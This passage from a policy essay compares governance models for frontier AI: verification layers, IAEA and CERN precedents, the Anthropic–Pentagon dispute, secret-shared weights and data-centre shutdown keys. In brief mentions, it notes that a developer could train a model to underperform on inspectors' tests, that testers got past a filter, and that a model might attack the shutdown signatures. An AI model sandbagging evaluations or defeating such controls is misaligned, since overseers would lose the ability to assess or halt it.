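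The best current reply to the objection is to combine several methods, since any one might fail. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks. Some use security features inside the chips, others use separate devices attached to the chips, and the rest rely on people, through measures such as interviews and whistleblower protection. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues also say that many of the devices do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

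Nuclear inspectors rely on overlapping checks too, because they cannot measure plutonium exactly. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, the planned capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, a 1 percent measurement error could hide the loss of 80 kilograms. That is ten times the amount the IAEA tries to detect, so it also uses cameras and seals. The comparison suggests that inspection can work even when counting is imperfect. But the IAEA has had decades to improve its methods, and its inspectors do not have to plan for uranium becoming easier to turn into a bomb every year.

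Counting chips would not enforce every proposed limit. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability and to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). To enforce such an agreement, inspectors would have to test the models themselves, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

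### Inspection before a joint laboratory

Some safety advocates who consider a "CERN for AI" a distraction want governments to first agree on a treaty banning the most dangerous developments, and then create an agency to check compliance. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as a precedent, but the IAEA opened in 1957 and the treaty followed in 1968. The order may matter less than they think, and a modest AI agency could start work before governments agreed on what to ban.

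In 1946 American experts, including Oppenheimer, argued in the Acheson–Lilienthal report that inspectors could never keep up with nuclear plants owned by rival countries, so an international authority should own all the dangerous ones. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan that followed. Inspection replaced international ownership as the main proposal because governments would accept it, and it has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

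For AI, the argument for starting with inspection is strong because every plan for an exclusive project depends on it. MacAskill's draft treaty rewards countries that have "verifiably" not trained large models, but does not specify who would verify this outside the membership. Without inspectors, a project's managers would not know whether they had a five-month lead or none, and would be foolish to pause. Inspectors would be useful even if the joint project never came about.

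An effective agency might take too long to develop; Bostrom warns that it could take many years or decades. The IAEA opened less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but its early inspections were limited, and the major powers wanted it to exist. In September 2026 Amodei asked the UN Security Council to work out how to verify what AI models can do. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that concerns about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador warned against exclusive clubs and promoted open-source models.

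China is building its own institution. In July, 29 countries, not including the United States, agreed in Shanghai to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). If Washington led a forum of its own, as Altman proposes, each side could end up certifying its allies without inspecting the other side. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for a framework within a year that includes all countries, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

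A direct arrangement between the United States and China may be more realistic. In October the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The system would involve no inspectors and no limits. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a crisis hotline, in 1963, and did not allow inspectors at the gates of each other's factories until 25 years later.

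## Who could decide, stop or seize the technology?

Inspectors can report what a project is building, but only the people who control the project can stop it. The five models give that control to different people. In the table, the CERN row assumes a council like CERN's, with one vote per country, and the Intelsat row follows MacAskill's plan for Forethought.

| | Who approves a training run | Who approves release | Who can order a halt | Who gets access | Who could take it over |
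|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The government | The government | The government | Government agencies, and others they choose | The president or a few insiders |
| CERN | Managers, within a budget the council sets | The council, though its rules favour publication | The council | Members' researchers, and everyone for published work | The country where the computers are |
| Intelsat | Members by majority vote, so in effect the United States | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States, and perhaps any founder with a kill switch | Members, and countries in good standing on restricted terms | The United States, for the half of the data centres on its soil |
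| Telephone | The company | The company | The company, or a regulator under a separate safety law | Any lawful customer, on equal terms | The government, if Congress authorises it |
| Open investment | The company, unless the government forbids it | The company and the government together | Either of them | Paying customers, within limits the government sets | The host government, at a cost |

It is uncertain who could halt a project modelled on Intelsat. The United States could probably order or block a pause with its own votes, but Forethought's plan also gives the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. The plan doesn't specify whether one leader could use them without the others. If one could, a single country such as New Zealand could stop the whole project during an unrelated dispute.

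The last column reflects both the law and who has soldiers nearby. Switzerland agreed in 1955 not to enter CERN's premises without the laboratory's consent. It has had little reason to break that promise, because a country gains no power over others by occupying a particle accelerator. A host country would have more reason to seize a data centre that held the world's best AI model.

The US government has taken over private companies before. In July 1918 Congress authorised President Wilson to take control of the telephone network, and the Post Office ran it for a year. AT&T's managers kept their jobs and its shareholders received compensation. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, but Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and the owners got their mills back. An AI company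 might have the same legal protection, but a ruling after two months might come too late if the government had already copied the model's weights.

### A dangerous model that would sell

Suppose a project finishes training a model, and tests show that it can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids. The same skill makes it the best programming tool on the market. The people running the project expect the model to earn $20 billion a year in profit and want to release it with a filter meant to block dangerous requests. Outside testers have already got past the filter twice.

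State control, as in a Manhattan Project, deals well with a dangerous release, because the contractor would need permission from the government, which could refuse immediately and would not need the revenue. But the government could keep the model for itself, so state control is bad at preventing dangerous secret use. An agency that breaks into foreign networks would want the model badly, and the public might never learn that the agency had it.

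Under CERN's original rules, a laboratory would publish the model instead of selling it. If closed teams had developed the model, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes for sensitive programmes, the member countries would decide whether to release it, and some might want the licence income. If each country had one vote, a majority could approve the release even if the country with the most vulnerable power grid objected.

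Under Forethought's plan, any four founders could block the release. This would be the strongest barrier in the table, but the draft treaty leaves out the founders' veto. The founders would also be shareholders, which would give them a financial reason to approve the release. Of the $20 billion, the United States would receive $10.4 billion and the other eight founders would share $3 billion. An ally with weak defences might still vote against the release, since its share could be less than the cost of one long blackout.

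A telephone-style regulator would check whether the company was offering the model to similar customers on similar terms, but would have no power to question whether the model should be on sale. Equal-access rules could widen the release, because competing coding tools could demand the model too. Stopping the release would require a safety law, such as the approval rule in the MONITOR Act.

Bostrom's open investment model normally requires the consent of both the company and the government. Here the company has already agreed, so only the government can still refuse, and the model protects the public no better than a licensing law would. The company's veto matters when a government wants to use AI in a way the company considers dangerous. Anthropic and the Defense Department had a dispute of that kind in 2026.

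### The Defense Department and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the company believed that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

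Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on February 24, 2026. He said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the department's supply chain and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

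Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and the next day the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth issued the two designations under different laws, and the courts have split over them. On August 27 Lin struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

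The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

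Clearinghouse's litigation record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, shows that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling stops the government from banning it everywhere else.

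Anthropic's veto partly worked. The company never supplied Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. But OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal did not deny the military a frontier model. In the single-company version of open investment, the military would have no other supplier, so a refusal would matter much more and the government would have much more reason to override it.

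The restrictions were also only contractual. The U.S. District Court found it undisputed that once Anthropic delivers a model to the department, the company cannot see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down. A developer in this position can refuse to hand over a model, or can train it beforehand to decline certain tasks, but has no technical control over later use.

The year's other episodes suggest that the government can stop a company more easily than it can direct one. In June, one directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, whereas in February an ultimatum backed by the president did not change two clauses of a contract. In other cases the government has used softer methods, such as the promises in the Accord and the National Security Agency's reported request for a pause in cryptography research.

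The government also needs the companies, which makes it hard to shun a developer whose model its intelligence agencies want to use. In April, while the supply-chain dispute was in court, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

### Fear of the state and fear of the company

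Of the kinds of project that might end up effectively governing the world, MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to do so, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take control of it.

If a company did get that far, MacAskill and Hadshar see few safeguards inside it. Its chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Corporate rules are not designed for political power, and nobody has tested them on it. Even if the rules worked, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small part of society. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect the government to step in eventually, in haste and without partners, so they would prefer it to lead a multilateral project from the start.

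A race among several companies would spread power more widely, but Forethought's plan treats the race as a separate danger because it leaves less time for caution.

Bostrom worries more about the state. AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, which might make a coup easier. At present a leader who wants to seize power needs many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A government that owned AGI might need very few. Bostrom therefore wants a separate company that can say no to the government and whose work is more visible to people outside the security services.

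MacAskill and Hadshar concede that governments may have fewer checks on them than companies do. Their remedy is to involve more governments. In a deliberately simple model, they give each democratic leader a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and they assume that all the leaders in charge would have to agree. With one leader the risk is 20 percent. With four it is much lower:

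0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent

This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are unrelated. Suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance of a world crisis, and that in a crisis each leader's chance of wanting autocracy rises to 60 percent. If each leader's overall chance stays at 20 percent, the chance that all four want autocracy is about 1.3 percent, more than eight times as high. One reader of the note similarly worried that one political movement might capture several democracies at once, because voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home.

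Even a 1.3 percent risk is far better than 20 percent. Whether every leader has a real veto matters more, because if one country has a majority of the votes and can ignore its partners, the risk returns to about 20 percent, however many partners it has.

Another reader doubted that any government could be trusted with AGI, because no democracy has ever had officials who could seize so much power so quickly. This reader suggested training AI on many small computers with many owners, but accepted that this may not be possible yet. This approach would make a takeover harder, but nobody could order a halt if a model turned out to be dangerous.

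The practical disagreement is about how easily a government should be able to seize an AI company. MacAskill and Hadshar rely on the threat of seizure to keep a company from becoming too powerful. Bostrom wants to make seizure difficult, partly by placing data centres and weights in other countries. Those measures would protect a well-run company from a bad government, but they would also help a company whose executives were trying to take power. Shutdown keys held by several countries are better protection in this respect, because the countries could stop the data centres whether officials or executives had taken control.

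### How Britain lost its atomic rights

A joint project would reduce the danger only if the partners kept their rights after the technology proved powerful. The United States eventually gave up its majority in Intelsat, as the members had expected, but a satellite network could not win a war, so Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is a more demanding test.

Scientists working in Britain were the first to show, in 1940 and 1941, that a bomb was practical. In August 1943, in Quebec, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to combine their countries' work. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or pass information to others, without the other's consent. In September 1944, at Hyde Park, New York, they agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. On paper, the Quebec agreement gave Britain a veto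 over the use of the bomb, and in July 1945 Britain formally consented to the bombing of Japan.

Both agreements were secret, and Congress had approved neither. After Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park agreement, which someone had misfiled. Truman signed another promise of cooperation with Britain and Canada in November 1945. But on August 1, 1946, he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred sharing the information Britain wanted with any foreign country. Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote the Act, later said that Congress would have acted differently if it had known what Roosevelt had promised.

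Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It still had a claim to half the uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the American programme needed. In January 1948 it let the Americans have the ore and gave up its veto, in return for a limited exchange of information. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, relying heavily on what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

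Publishing an AI agreement and putting it to Congress would avoid part of this problem. Congress could not then break the agreement by accident, although it could still override it with a later law. The history also suggests that partners do better if they hold something the leading country needs. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have chip industries that meet this condition, because an American project would keep needing new chips and chipmaking machines.

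The allies might lose their bargaining power soon after the project succeeded, because an AGI that was good at engineering could help the United States replace its foreign suppliers. Britain could recover because it was able to build its own bomb within six years, but an ally that had given up frontier training to join the AGI project could be much further behind.

### Dividing the weights

Because a promise can fail in this way, both plans add technical guarantees. Forethought's version would, if the technology allows, encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody could read them unless six founders agreed. The plan does not specify a method. A standard one, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, would work like this:

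1. The project encrypts the finished weights with a key, which is a very large secret number, and deletes every readable copy.
2. It splits the key into nine shares, gives one to each founder and deletes the original key.
3. When the members want to use the model, at least six founders send their shares to a secure computer.
4. The computer rebuilds the key from the shares and decrypts the weights.

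Someone with only five shares would learn nothing about the key. In a smaller example, the key is 7 and any two of three countries can recover it. The project picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point is not enough, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require six countries out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

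The mathematics is reliable, but the first step requires trusting the country that hosts the training. The weights are readable during training, so the host could secretly keep a copy. They must also be readable inside the chips whenever the model runs. Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, but this helps only if the host cannot break into the chip. The host would also still have researchers who knew how to train another model.

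Dividing the weights is therefore most useful for a model that the members have decided not to run, such as the one that can attack power grids. It would stop a single government from taking that model out of storage. But four founders could keep it locked away when the others urgently needed it, for example to find flaws before an attacker did.

### Data centres that need permission to run

Bostrom's shutdown keys would control the machines instead of the file. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. In practice, this could work as follows:

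1. Each country creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which engineers build into the data centre's hardware.
2. Every day the data centre sends out a new random number.
3. Each country that wants the data centre to continue signs the number with its private key and sends it back. Yesterday's signature is useless because the number has changed.
4. The hardware checks the signatures against the public keys and counts the valid ones. If there are enough, the chips run for another day, and otherwise they stop.

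The required number of messages determines how many countries it takes to stop the data centre. If M countries hold keys and any k of them should be able to cause a halt, the number required is:

N = M − k + 1

With nine foreign countries and a two-thirds rule, it would take six refusals to stop the data centre (k = 6), so it would need four messages to keep running (N = 4). Five refusals would still leave four messages, but a sixth would leave only three. If N were 9, any one country could stop the data centre.

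A host government that wanted to ignore its partners could defeat an ordinary kill switch by cutting the cable that carries the stop signal. But if the data centre needed signed messages to keep running, cutting the cable would shut it down.

The system works only if the host cannot remove or bypass the check, even with its own engineers in the building and months to work on the hardware, and if nobody steals the keys or pressures the countries that hold them. The signatures would also have to withstand attack by the model itself, which is a realistic worry now that researchers using Claude have seriously weakened a proposed signature method.

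The biggest gap is that American companies own many data centres with no such check. A government that obtained readable weights could move the model there and ignore the keys. The two guarantees would therefore work much better together. Shutdown keys could stop a model already running, and divided weights would make it harder to restart elsewhere.

The United States would have to accept all this in advance, and its dispute with Anthropic suggests that it would be reluctant. Reuters reported that the judges who ruled for the Pentagon took seriously the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Shutdown keys would deliberately give foreign governments the power to cause such shutdowns. The United States might agree if its armed forces could keep separate data centres without the keys, but those would be the obvious place for it to run a seized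 model.
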